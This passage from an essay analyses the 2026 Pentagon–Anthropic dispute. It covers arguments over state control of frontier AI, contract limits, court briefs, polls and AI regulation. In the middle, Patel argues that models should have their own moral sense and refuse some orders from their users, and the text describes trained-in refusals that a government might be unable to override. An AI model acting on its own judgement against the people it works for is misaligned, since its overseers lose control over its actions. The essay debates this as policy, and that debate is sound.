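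Michael described the ordinary remedy for his worry when he said he wanted every developer on the same terms "because I need redundancy". The Pentagon had most of that by September. His worry justifies buying from several companies and turning down a contract with awkward conditions, but it is a much weaker reason for also keeping a company out of contractors' work.

### Thompson's argument from power

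Thompson agrees with Luckey about democracy, but he says that his own argument is "much more basic and brutal". He made it just after the ban, as the United States was attacking Iran, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A law has force only if somebody can enforce it. Thompson calls international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state.
2. A few capabilities limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it cannot bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
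3. AI is on its way to becoming a capability of that kind. Here Thompson borrows from Amodei, who said in January that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that builds such AI and keeps the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the US military.
5. The United States will not tolerate an independent power of that kind.

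Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about the use of its AI to Congress and the president, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson's points about enforcement and nuclear weapons describe the world as it is now, but his claim that AI will become comparable is a forecast. He says current models are "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military", so the choice he describes does not yet apply to Claude. He even allows that the dispute could be "ending as it should", with the Pentagon replacing Claude with a competitor. This third option remains available as long as the forecast has not come true.

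Wiblin accuses Thompson of going from predicting that powerful governments will crush companies that defy them to approving of such conduct. Wiblin argues that even if the prediction is right, the conduct is not therefore acceptable, and he thinks it is dangerous to stop objecting to unlawful acts because they are unsurprising. Thompson had already answered a similar complaint in The a16z Show's *Ben Thompson* (2026), where he said his article was not normative and that by "intolerable" he meant intolerable to people with power. He regretted leaving that caveat out.

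Wiblin's reading of the article is still understandable. Thompson ends it by telling Anthropic to align itself with reality, and he says he would prefer the US government to hold this power rather than Amodei because the president and Congress are elected. But that reason is Luckey's argument, and the talk of guns and missiles adds nothing to it. On its own, the realist argument is advice to a company about the risks it is running.

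Thompson also admitted on The a16z Show that if Anthropic followed this advice before Congress acted, the National Security Agency could exploit large loopholes in existing law. He shares Anthropic's concern about surveillance and wants Congress to legislate.

Wiblin's other objection is that the government did not act like a government afraid of a rival. If officials had believed that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he argues, they would have:

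- dealt with the whole industry;
- worried about designs leaking to China;
- asked Congress for new powers;
- tried to keep AI researchers on their side.

The Trump administration punished one company and signed with its competitors. OpenAI and xAI accepted looser contract terms, but that would not make them less dangerous as rivals to the state. Programmable Mutter offers an explanation that fits the events of February better. It argues that the administration wants top-down authority but relies on private companies to carry out its plans, so it needs them to be obedient.

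Events in June were closer to what Thompson had predicted. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the government classified Fable as a dangerous munition three days after its release and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. This time officials were reacting to what a model could do. Thompson wrote that he was not surprised, and that if this model was not powerful enough to warrant such action, the next one or the one after would be.

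The order is weak evidence for his view. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which concerns misuse by customers rather than the company's own power. His prediction is also hard to disprove, because it always allows for one more model.

So far Anthropic has kept its red lines and survived, though it lost the Pentagon as a customer. In September Reuters still described its planned stock market listing as highly anticipated. In a reply recorded the day before Lin blocked the wider bans, Wiblin had argued that the United States was still mostly a nation of laws and that Anthropic had a good chance in court. A realist could answer that the government obeys its courts because little is at stake yet. That may be right, but it again depends on the forecast.

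### Smith's argument from the monopoly on force

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks Thompson's argument "has to carry the day". In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* he adds an account of what a state would lose by tolerating a rival. Smith is a friend of Amodei and dislikes how Hegseth behaved, so he did not reach this conclusion out of loyalty to the Pentagon. His argument has four steps:

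1. A state must have a monopoly on force. If a private militia can defeat it, the state can no longer make laws, protect the public or carry out the will of the people.
2. This is why private citizens may not own the most powerful weapons. An American can own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb, which would let its owner destroy a city before the army could react.
3. Frontier AI will eventually be as powerful as a nuclear bomb, or more so.
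4. The company that controls such an AI will control that power.

Smith argues that any state will therefore try to take some control of frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. He says developers can either submit to the state's monopoly or try to overthrow the state, and he recommends submitting.

The first two steps of Smith's argument describe states and weapons today. He takes his forecast about AI's power from people in the industry, including Amodei. His claim about control is also a forecast, and he makes it conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, not becoming "fully autonomous". If nobody can control such a system, Amodei will not have a private superweapon, and the Pentagon would not gain one by taking over his company.

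If both forecasts are right, Smith has a good case against leaving a superweapon under one company's command, but that case falls well short of justifying "any lawful use". On Weber's definition, a state can license a company to own something dangerous and still keep its monopoly on legitimate force. Anthropic refused to supply a tool for two purposes but did not ask to use force itself, and a government that buys the tool from someone else keeps its monopoly. Smith's argument also does not settle whether the military, the president or Congress should set the rules.

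Much of Smith's article is about a different danger, public misuse of AI. He imagines an angry teenager who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards and has it order a lethal virus, and he asks why the public can use such agents without a licence. This is an argument for regulating everybody's access to AI, and it has little bearing on who should set the terms of a military contract.

The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* also distinguishes present models from future ones, but it reaches a more moderate conclusion. It paraphrases the Pentagon's position as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it" and finds this defensible for today's technology, provided that the military is subject to civilian democratic oversight. It argues that as AI spreads into security and civil life, the stakes will be too high for governments to act only as customers and occasional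 regulators. It suggests new kinds of partnership between states and companies but gives little detail about them.

### Whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon

Thompson and Smith both rely on a comparison with nuclear weapons that was in use well before this dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness* to argue for a government project. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay quotes him as calling it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. His argument addresses a more basic question than Luckey's, which is who should build the technology in the first place. If the state built its own models, it would have no developer's terms to argue about.

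Just after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, according to The Strategist. Patel responds to Aschenbrenner that nobody is qualified to oversee superintelligence. He agrees that entrusting it to private companies is crazy, but sees no reason to expect the Pentagon or the White House to do better.

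Money is another obstacle, and Thompson described it himself on The a16z Show. He put government contracts in the single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's capital spending was in the hundreds of billions a year and approaching a trillion. Developers can pay for that only by selling to everyone. He compared them to the early Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce sold chips to the government but would not design chips for it. Noyce thought the larger consumer and business market would pay for faster improvement, which would also give the government better chips. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, began as a government program, so their makers never expected to choose their customers.

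Thompson also noted that a state can track and intercept fissile material much more easily than software. This makes AI harder for any government to control, even one that has taken over the leading AI developer.

Patel rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He writes that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation, a general change with thousands of uses across the economy. Thompson's reasoning, applied to the industrial revolution, would have let the government requisition any factory and destroy any manufacturer that refused its terms. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, such as poison gas and eventually nuclear bombs, but free societies restricted those weapons and left most of industry in private hands. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, and he also wants laws against government abuse of it.

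The United States did give itself power over factories in the Defense Production Act. But Congress set limits on that power, and it does not include destroying a company for objecting to a contract term, so on the whole the example supports Patel.

His other objection is that the nuclear comparison assumes a single private builder. Anthropic had perhaps half a dozen competitors, and the Pentagon could sign a contract with one of them instead. None was ready for classified work in January, so at first the Pentagon had less choice than Patel implies, but it solved that problem within months.

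Smith also wrote that if several companies each controlled a superintelligence, the world would belong to "a small set of warlords" and every government would be subordinate to them. A second supplier gives the Pentagon another model to use, but it does not help a state that has become weaker than all its suppliers.

Patel's reply assumes that AI will spread quickly. He expects many developers to match today's frontier models within 12 months, and governments to be able to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without asking a company's permission. If so, no developer would stay far enough ahead to dominate a state. The Strategist is less confident, because an AI that can improve itself might turn one company's small advantage into a lead that nobody could close. Patel accepts that a company that could use such a lead to take over the world should not be in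 private hands. Smith agrees, but he and Patel disagree about whether such a company is likely to exist.

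## The case that developers may set conditions on state customers

Patel attacked the ban on Anthropic, although he would probably have refused the company's terms himself. Most of Anthropic's defenders see no contradiction in this, because they think a seller may attach conditions to its product and a government that dislikes them may buy elsewhere, but may not punish the seller for asking.

### Declining to buy

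In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel drafted the statement he thinks Hegseth should have made. In this draft, Hegseth says that the military never wants to depend on a private company that could cut it off for breaking the company's terms, especially when "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" are so ambiguous. Patel thinks this case would have been very reasonable, and he writes that he would not have felt the need to publish anything if the government had stopped there.

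Dean Ball, in *Clawed*, an essay from the week after the ban, worked out how the Pentagon could have done this. Ball had served in the Trump White House, where he was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan. He thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and said publicly that it would not accept such limits. That would have left the problem of subcontractors, since the military might buy another company's product that runs on Claude and carries Claude's terms. Ball suggested two ways to deal with it:

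- The Pentagon could advise its contractors not to accept policy limits from their own suppliers.
- It could add a clause to its purchasing rules for classified AI work that forbids contractors to impose or accept such limits, and give subcontractors a fixed period to waive them.

Ball accepts that if Anthropic still refused, these rules would shut it out of classified work for the Pentagon and its contractors. The D.C. Circuit has allowed a similar exclusion, so lost military sales alone cannot show whether the government declined to buy or punished a refusal. But Ball's clause would apply to every supplier, Anthropic could return by dropping its terms, and nobody would have called the company a threat to national security or told its civilian customers to leave.

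Some critics accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has argued for government oversight for years, replied that he might support a law letting a fire chief close streets for safety and still object if the chief closed them at random and demanded bribes. His reply is convincing because the dispute was about a particular use of government power. It would be less convincing from someone who thought the government should never override an AI company.

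### Ball's argument from property and law

Ball's main objection to the ban is that it attacked private property. He describes the message to American companies as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He imagines the military asking Google for every individual's search data, to use however it likes, and threatening to designate Google a supply-chain risk if the company objects. The government would pay for the data, but Google could not set terms or refuse to sell. Ball sees no difference in principle between this and what Hegseth did.

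Property rights alone don't establish that developers may set conditions on state customers, because American law already permits some forced sales. The government can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill military orders first. Ball's argument from the rule of law is stronger. Congress decided when the government may compel a company and what it owes in return, but Hegseth instead used a power that Ball understood to be for firms controlled by a foreign adversary. The D.C. Circuit has since read one of the two statutes more broadly than Ball did, but no court has found a legal basis for Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

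Ball also worries about the effect on other companies. He told EconTalk (2026), Russ Roberts's economics podcast, that when he worked in government, he used to tell foreign officials who found American politics unreliable to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, not Washington. Chinese technology companies cannot offer that assurance, because people assume they serve their military. Ball thinks the designation makes American companies look more like Chinese ones.

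Roberts put the opposing case to Ball, asking why a private company should dictate what the Pentagon may do when the Pentagon is responsible for keeping Americans safe. Ball concedes much of this. In *Clawed* he writes that the military should probably not agree to terms like Anthropic's, and that "private firms should not try to set them". He supports the limits but thinks they should be set by law. He also complains that passing a law is "increasingly a joke" in contemporary America, so people who want a policy soon use whatever means they have, including a defence contract.

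This concession doesn't weaken Ball's main argument, because a contract can be unwise without being illegitimate. He thinks the terms didn't grossly violate the norms of defence contracting, because two administrations had signed them.

### What a developer knows about its model

Anthropic defended its weapons limit partly as an engineering judgement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Nobody disputed in court that language models can diverge from their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgements in their training data, or that this is more dangerous when a model acts with little supervision. The company that trained a model has seen many of these failures, while a buyer may not have.

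Ball compares this to a fighter jet that its maker has certified only for certain conditions. An air force that flies the jet outside those conditions breaches the warranty. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is similar because it depends on what today's models can do. But Ball sees a difference between telling a pilot that a jet is not certified above some altitude and telling the pilot not to fly there. He thinks Anthropic did the second.

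The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude on prompts that imitate real work, and it knows what its staff ask the model to do. So the military knows more than the developer about the task, though less about the model's general weaknesses. This is a good reason for Anthropic to give detailed warnings, and perhaps to refuse any responsibility for uses it has warned against, but a weaker reason to prohibit those uses.

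A prohibition is easier to defend because a model that picks the wrong target could kill people who never agreed to the contract or the risk. A developer who thinks the buyer is underestimating this danger has a reason to do more than warn. The military would answer that it makes such judgements about every weapon it uses. Anthropic would then have to show that it understands this risk better than the military does. That is plausible while the technology is new, but will become less so as armies gain experience with it.

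The engineering argument does little for the limit on surveillance, since Amodei was mainly worried that AI would make mass surveillance work well.

### The argument from conscience

Amodei also gave a moral reason, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". Wiblin answers Luckey's appeal to democracy by quoting a joke from Twitter that refusing to do something immoral must be undemocratic, "because otherwise you're deciding what you do instead of the government". Patel likewise rejects the idea that citizens have a duty to help an elected leader who wants to spy on them or punish political opponents.

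Both are right that people may refuse such work, but that does not fully justify what Anthropic did. Someone who objects to a war can decline to make weapons for it, but Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the military while ruling out two uses. The usual defense, that a conditional offer takes nothing away from a buyer who can turn it down, is true as long as the buyer does not yet rely on the product. By February, the Pentagon had used Claude on classified networks for well over a year.

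Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defense secretary might willingly accept such conditions, even if they trust their own judgement, because the contract would restrain a less scrupulous successor. But a successor who disliked the restraint could demand a new contract, as Hegseth did.

It is also unclear whose moral objections count in a company. On the day of the ban, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that two coalitions of workers, including employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were asking their employers to also refuse unrestricted military use. By May the Pentagon had announced agreements with all four companies. The workers had no say in the terms, though they could still resign.

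### Who supported Anthropic in court

A varied group of outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the U.S. Department of War. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees filed one, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* put the number at 37. Wiblin counts OpenAI itself among Anthropic's supporters, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) lists these employees as acting "in their personal capacities".

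Microsoft (2026) did file as a company. It builds Anthropic's technology into products that it sells to the Pentagon, so it had money at stake. Microsoft asked the judge only for a pause while the parties negotiated. It made three main points:

- The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but made the designation effective at once for contractors, who would have to find, remove and replace Anthropic's technology in their products.
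- The government had never publicly used such a designation against an American company. Microsoft cited only one public order under related law, against a foreign software company, Acronis.
- If the government could use this power in a contract dispute, some companies might stop selling to it.

Microsoft, which sells to the military on a large scale, argued that if talks failed, the Pentagon could use established procedures that would do much less damage to the industry. This is close to Ball's position. Microsoft did not say whether Anthropic had been right to insist on its terms.

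Four technology trade groups filed together as Industry Trade Associations (2026). In a joint statement published by TechNet, one of the four, they said their brief described the harm to the industry and to the government's ability to buy products. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and a federal employees' union also filed in support, and 149 former judges did so in June. In the D.C. Circuit, a group of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) supported Anthropic.

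The breadth of this support is good evidence that many people thought the punishment was dangerous, but weaker evidence that they wanted developers to set limits on armies. A contractor could back Anthropic purely out of fear of being punished next.

### What Americans told pollsters

The poll that Wiblin cited offered a choice between two statements. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March which came closer to their view:

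| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| AI companies "should be able to restrict" what the military does with their tools | 44% |
| The military should be free to use AI tools "any way it wants" | 25% |
| Not sure | 32% |

The margin of error was 3.4 percentage points, so the lead is real. But the second statement is more extreme than the Pentagon's position that it should be able to use Claude in any lawful way. The poll also left out the option Ball prefers, in which Congress sets the limits.

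The public was also divided by party, with Democrats favouring the companies by 64 per cent to 10 and Republicans favouring the military by 47 to 24, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026).

Republicans gave different answers to a more specific question. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, polled 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the ban. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53 per cent would let companies rule out uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent would require them to give the military full access. In a memo on the same poll, ITIF (2026) put Republican support for letting companies set such limits at 43 per cent. The two polls are not strictly comparable because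 their questions and samples differ, but Republicans may dislike corporate limits in general more than they dislike limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

ITIF also asked about the threat to penalise Anthropic, which 47 per cent of respondents called government overreach and 29 per cent called necessary for national security. Among people who had heard of the dispute, the figures were 50 and 35 per cent.

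Other polls from early March found similar results. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, and nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Two advocacy groups also published polls. In Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53 per cent of voters said the government should not be able to force companies to provide unrestricted AI for military operations. ARI's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) takes its title from its main finding, which is based on a sample of 2,200 adults.

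Advocates tend to publish polls that help them, but the independent pollsters also found more support for the companies. All five surveys date from the weeks around the ban, when the dispute was in the news and before the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May. People may have changed their minds since.

### If only one company can supply the model

Patel's advice to buy elsewhere assumes that another seller exists. In February the Pentagon had no other seller, at least for classified work, but it could keep using Claude while it brought in rivals. For a short monopoly, then, the view needs only to add that a developer that sells to an army should not be able to withdraw without long notice.

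This view is much harder to defend when one company has a lasting monopoly. If only one company could build something a country needed for its defence, the state could not realistically refuse to buy, and few people would let the company set whatever terms it liked. The state would have a good case for compelling the company to sell, under a law that set limits and provided for payment. It would still have no good reason to ruin the company, since that would destroy the capability the state needed.

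Patel also points out that the threat of a ban may weaken as AI improves. Today a contractor can keep Claude out of its Pentagon work. If AI one day writes and runs most of a company's products, it may be impossible to keep the AI separate from that work. A large technology company forced to choose between its AI supplier and a Pentagon contract worth a tiny fraction of its revenue might give up the contract.

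### Vetoes and ordinary contract limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Ball replies that private companies limit what the military does with their technology all the time. For example, a satellite internet provider may forbid the use of its service in certain countries. He told EconTalk that procurement experts consider "all lawful use" the abnormal term, and that missile contracts don't include it.

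Some of these ordinary limits describe what the equipment can safely do and also restrict operations. No statute separates technical limits from operational ones, and Ball doubts that anyone could write one that did. Anthropic's limits differed in how much judgement they required. An officer can check whether a terminal is in a forbidden country, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a data search amounts to mass surveillance.

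The word "veto" is also misleading because Anthropic's limits were only written terms, which gave it no way to stop an operation. Even the phone call that Michael described would have been a request to relax a limit. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

A refusal trained into the model is much closer to a veto, because it takes effect before any lawyer can object. On EconTalk, Ball described OpenAI's approach as a system that could recognize in real time that a request amounted to domestic mass surveillance "and say no to the government". If that description is right, the Pentagon rejected a limit it could have ignored in an emergency but accepted one it might be unable to override.

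### Whether developers treat their customers alike

A developer's conditions would look less principled if it imposed them only on customers it disliked. Anthropic has a fairly good answer to this charge, because it gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave its commercial customers and kept the same two limits under both Biden and Trump.

Anthropic's limits are narrower than the principles behind them might suggest. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. This fits Amodei's concern about abuses inside democracies, but it does little to protect the privacy of foreigners. The weapons limit has a similar gap. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief, supporting neither side, in which four organisations argued that Anthropic's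 focus on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, which its terms did not rule out.

Other developers set different limits. Microsoft told the court that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. The second limit is much looser than Anthropic's, because it would let a machine choose its own targets once humans had started the war. Microsoft also said its position was "consistent with the law", so it could sign an agreement for lawful use without contradicting itself. Anthropic could not, because it wanted to rule out some uses that the law allows.

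## The case that restrictions on AI strengthen the state

Ball and Patel both want laws to limit what the government does with AI. But the government would have to enforce those laws against itself, and some critics think that most restrictions on AI would leave the government stronger. They worry mainly about rules on who may train, release or download powerful models. People who propose such rules usually want to prevent accidents and misuse, but the critics argue that if the public loses access to a powerful technology while the army and police keep it, citizens become weaker relative to the state.

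### From the monopoly on force to AI rules

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The state already holds the monopoly on force. It has the police, soldiers and prisons.
2. The state enforces any restriction on AI, and it tends to exempt its own security bodies.
3. The restricted models are useful for coercion. They can sort intercepted messages, follow people across many cameras and perhaps one day operate weapons.
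4. A restriction therefore takes these abilities from everyone except the body that already has the force, so power shifts towards the state.

This argument depends mostly on the exemption for the state, because a rule that kept a model from everyone, including the army, would not widen the gap between the state and its citizens.

Noah Smith also starts from the monopoly on force, but he concludes that the state should control frontier AI. He compares it to tanks and nuclear bombs, which ordinary people can do without. Patel expects people to get news and advice and do most of their business through AI, so a government that controlled it would control much more than weapons.

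A state can also gain from a restriction without using the restricted models, because a company that needs a licence has a reason to please whoever grants it. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that policymakers have moved quickly to constrain frontier developers, while the government's power to punish those developers has few clear limits. He thinks this puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

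### Patel on obedient workers and vague rules

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel says AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already have. A government starts with a monopoly on force, and AI would add a workforce that carries out every order without question.

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Patel's examples are the East German border guards who would not shoot in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose instruments showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not passing it on. An AI that reliably did what its user wanted would remove this check. Patel would therefore like models to have a robust moral sense of their own, with competing companies writing different principles for them. He thinks it would be very dangerous for the government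 to dictate those principles.

Much of the surveillance he fears is already legal. Under current law, he writes, the Fourth Amendment does not protect data that people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider, and the government can obtain it in bulk without a warrant. In his February statement, which Stratechery reproduces, Amodei similarly writes that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Until now no agency has had enough staff to go through it all. Thompson, who calls AI a "friction solvent", agrees that many apparent safeguards were just friction.

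Patel's main argument against regulation is that a government could interpret terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" however it liked. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs were misguided. They could treat a refusal to help with mass surveillance as a threat to national security, or a model trained to refuse unconstitutional orders as an autonomy risk.

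He has some evidence that governments stretch words in this way. The 2001 Patriot Act allowed the collection of records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency relied on that word to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, with a secret court's approval. The Anthropic rulings also show how much wording can matter, since the Pentagon lost under a statute about an "adversary" and won under one that refers to "any person".

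But these examples are reasons to draft laws narrowly, and they don't rule out regulation altogether. A law that requires developers to publish the results of a specified test leaves officials much less to interpret than a ban on "autonomy risk". Patel accepts that some regulation is inevitable and could help, but he says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse.

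Officials can also pressure developers without an AI law. Patel himself points out that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic under statutes that Congress had not written for AI. The June order on Fable used export controls and, according to Coinlive, covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Keeping AI unregulated would leave these powers in place, though a dedicated regulator would add to them.

### The cost of watching every camera

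Patel illustrates the threat by estimating what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. His answer is about $30 billion a year, based on four assumptions:

- The country has 100 million cameras.
- A model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds.
- Each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes text and images.
- A fairly good open-weight model can read a million tokens for 10 cents.

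A camera that supplies one frame every ten seconds produces about 3.15 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens, processing them costs about $315. For 100 million cameras, the annual cost is about $31.5 billion.

Patel also assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. The same work would cost about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He suggests that by 2030 it might cost less than remodelling the White House. Four tenfold reductions would reduce the cost to about $3 million, though prices may not keep falling that fast.

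The total depends directly on each assumption. Looking at every camera once a second would cost $315 billion, and once a minute about $5 billion. The estimate covers only the cost of reading the images, not the model's written descriptions, the network to carry the video or the staff to act on the results. Many cameras belong to shops and households, and connecting them all might be harder than analysing the footage, a problem cheaper tokens would not solve. But a police force does not need to cover the whole country. At Patel's prices, a city with 20,000 connected cameras could analyse their footage for about $6.3 million a year.

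Patel's estimate is a good reason to think that AI will make surveillance cheap. It is much weaker evidence that restrictions on AI help the state, because his calculation uses a model that anybody can download. He expects open-weight models to match the best systems of early 2027 at surveillance by 2028 at the latest, and a government could then ignore developers that refused to help. The state's advantage in this example comes from its access to the cameras and its power to arrest people, which it would have with or without a law on frontier models.

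### Thompson's case for open models

If the danger is that too few people control powerful AI, one remedy is to let everybody have it. Thompson argues for this in Stratechery, using the term "open source" for models that people can download:

1. If all AI systems were closed, their owners would have unimaginable power.
2. A few responsible companies cannot keep AI to themselves, because others have massive incentives to build their own models.
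3. Once AI has spread, the best defence against AI will be more AI, so open models are safer in the end.

Thompson's main worry is about companies, but open models would also protect people against some uses of state power. When the government barred foreigners from Fable, Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic could not have cut off people who had a copy of the model on their own computers.

Events have supported his point about rival developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, unsettled Silicon Valley in July by performing almost as well as the best American models.

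His claim about defence is true only of some threats. A company can use AI to find and fix holes in its software before an attacker finds them, but a citizen with a model on a laptop cannot stop the police from watching a street. Patel says he would like to believe citizens could use AI to check the government as effectively as the government can use it to monitor them, but he doesn't expect it. Open weights make it harder to cut citizens off from AI, but they also make it easier to get around developers' red lines.

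Thompson calls Anthropic a vocal opponent of open-source models. Amodei said in July that he had "never advocated" a ban on them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had just signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, and Axios described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. In its position on open weights, Anthropic argues for limiting China's access to advanced chips and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. These measures would slow some open-weight developers but would not make it illegal to publish a model.

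Marc Andreessen has opposed a ban for years. In 2023 he said on a podcast that it would be an attack on free speech, because the government would be telling people that they "can't write code and put it on the internet" (Fortune, 2023). He objects to the ban itself, regardless of who gains from it.

### Developers' own warnings

Some critics think that developers gave the state its best argument against them. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, an essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that Anthropic and other companies spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for controls on its spread. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a better claim to control AI than a company does. The essay describes the developers' position as partly an attempt at regulatory capture, through rules that would keep competitors out. In its account, they did not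 expect a government to agree that AI was too dangerous to leave alone and then refuse to trust them with it.

Thompson turns Amodei's comparison against him in this way. But Takshashila Institution also claims that the US government was using the same logic, and the court record gives little support for this. Michael's memo was about sabotage, unpredictable models and Anthropic's conduct in the talks. The government could have made the same points about a supplier of ordinary software. The nuclear comparison probably did more to make the ban look reasonable to outsiders than to cause it.

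Andreessen's charge of hypocrisy is also about people who asked for state control and then disliked the result. Wiblin answered it with his example of a corrupt fire chief, but he also thinks the charge reduces a complicated subject to whether there should be more or less government control. People who support AI regulation constantly disagree about which rules would help. He adds that someone can believe a decision belongs to the city government and still object to what the mayor decides.

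Wiblin is right that these views are consistent, but that does not answer a related criticism from Patel. He calls Anthropic naive for urging regulation and opposing a moratorium on state AI laws, because he thinks more regulation would give officials even more power to apply the kind of pressure they put on Anthropic. Even after officials have abused their power, the public might still want the government to be able to act on AI in an emergency, but the law should specify when it may do so and let those affected appeal.

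### Who gains from four kinds of restriction

Not all AI restrictions favour the state. The table describes typical versions of four kinds of restriction, but a real law could differ from them.

| Restriction | Binds | Exempts | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for training the most capable models | Developers above some threshold | Smaller developers, and military projects if the law leaves them out | The licensing agency, and developers just below the threshold |
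| Limits on release | Developers, and through them the public | Customers the government approves, probably including its own agencies | Security agencies and approved companies |
| Bans on open weights | People who publish downloadable models, and their users | Foreign publishers beyond the law's reach, and agencies that keep private copies | Closed developers, and a government able to put pressure on them |
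| Limits on government use | Police, armed forces and intelligence agencies | Private companies, and any agency with a special exception | Citizens, and the courts and legislators who oversee the agencies |

Limits on release fit the argument best, because the model already exists and a government that blocks its sale to the public may still be able to use it. Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This power would not necessarily help the state against its citizens, but it would if the law let security agencies use the blocked models.

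Stopping a training run is different, because then nobody has the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the government to be able to block risky training. This power would give the state leverage over the developer, the danger that worries Patel most, but it would not give the state a new tool for coercion unless the state trained the model itself or exempted a contractor.

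Restrictions may also benefit the companies that already lead. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A post apparently by Amodei, preserved in the Code/X Archive, answers that SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic objected to a lower threshold in an earlier bill. It also argues that tougher tests for frontier models, and limits on the pace of only the best ones, would help competitors catch up.

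That is a good answer as long as the threshold stays well above what most competitors spend. Frontier training has been getting more expensive, so a fixed threshold could cover more companies every year. The post also argues that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. If so, removing the rules would not spread power evenly.

A state could also buy part of a developer, which would make it owner, regulator and customer at once. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about taking shares or a part of their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. In the essay, Adam Thierer opposes all such plans and prefers broad taxes and general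 rules. A rule against cyberattacks, for example, punishes people who carry them out but does not require developers to get permission to train a model. It therefore gives officials less leverage, though a state might still exempt its own hackers.

### Hazards that harm everyone

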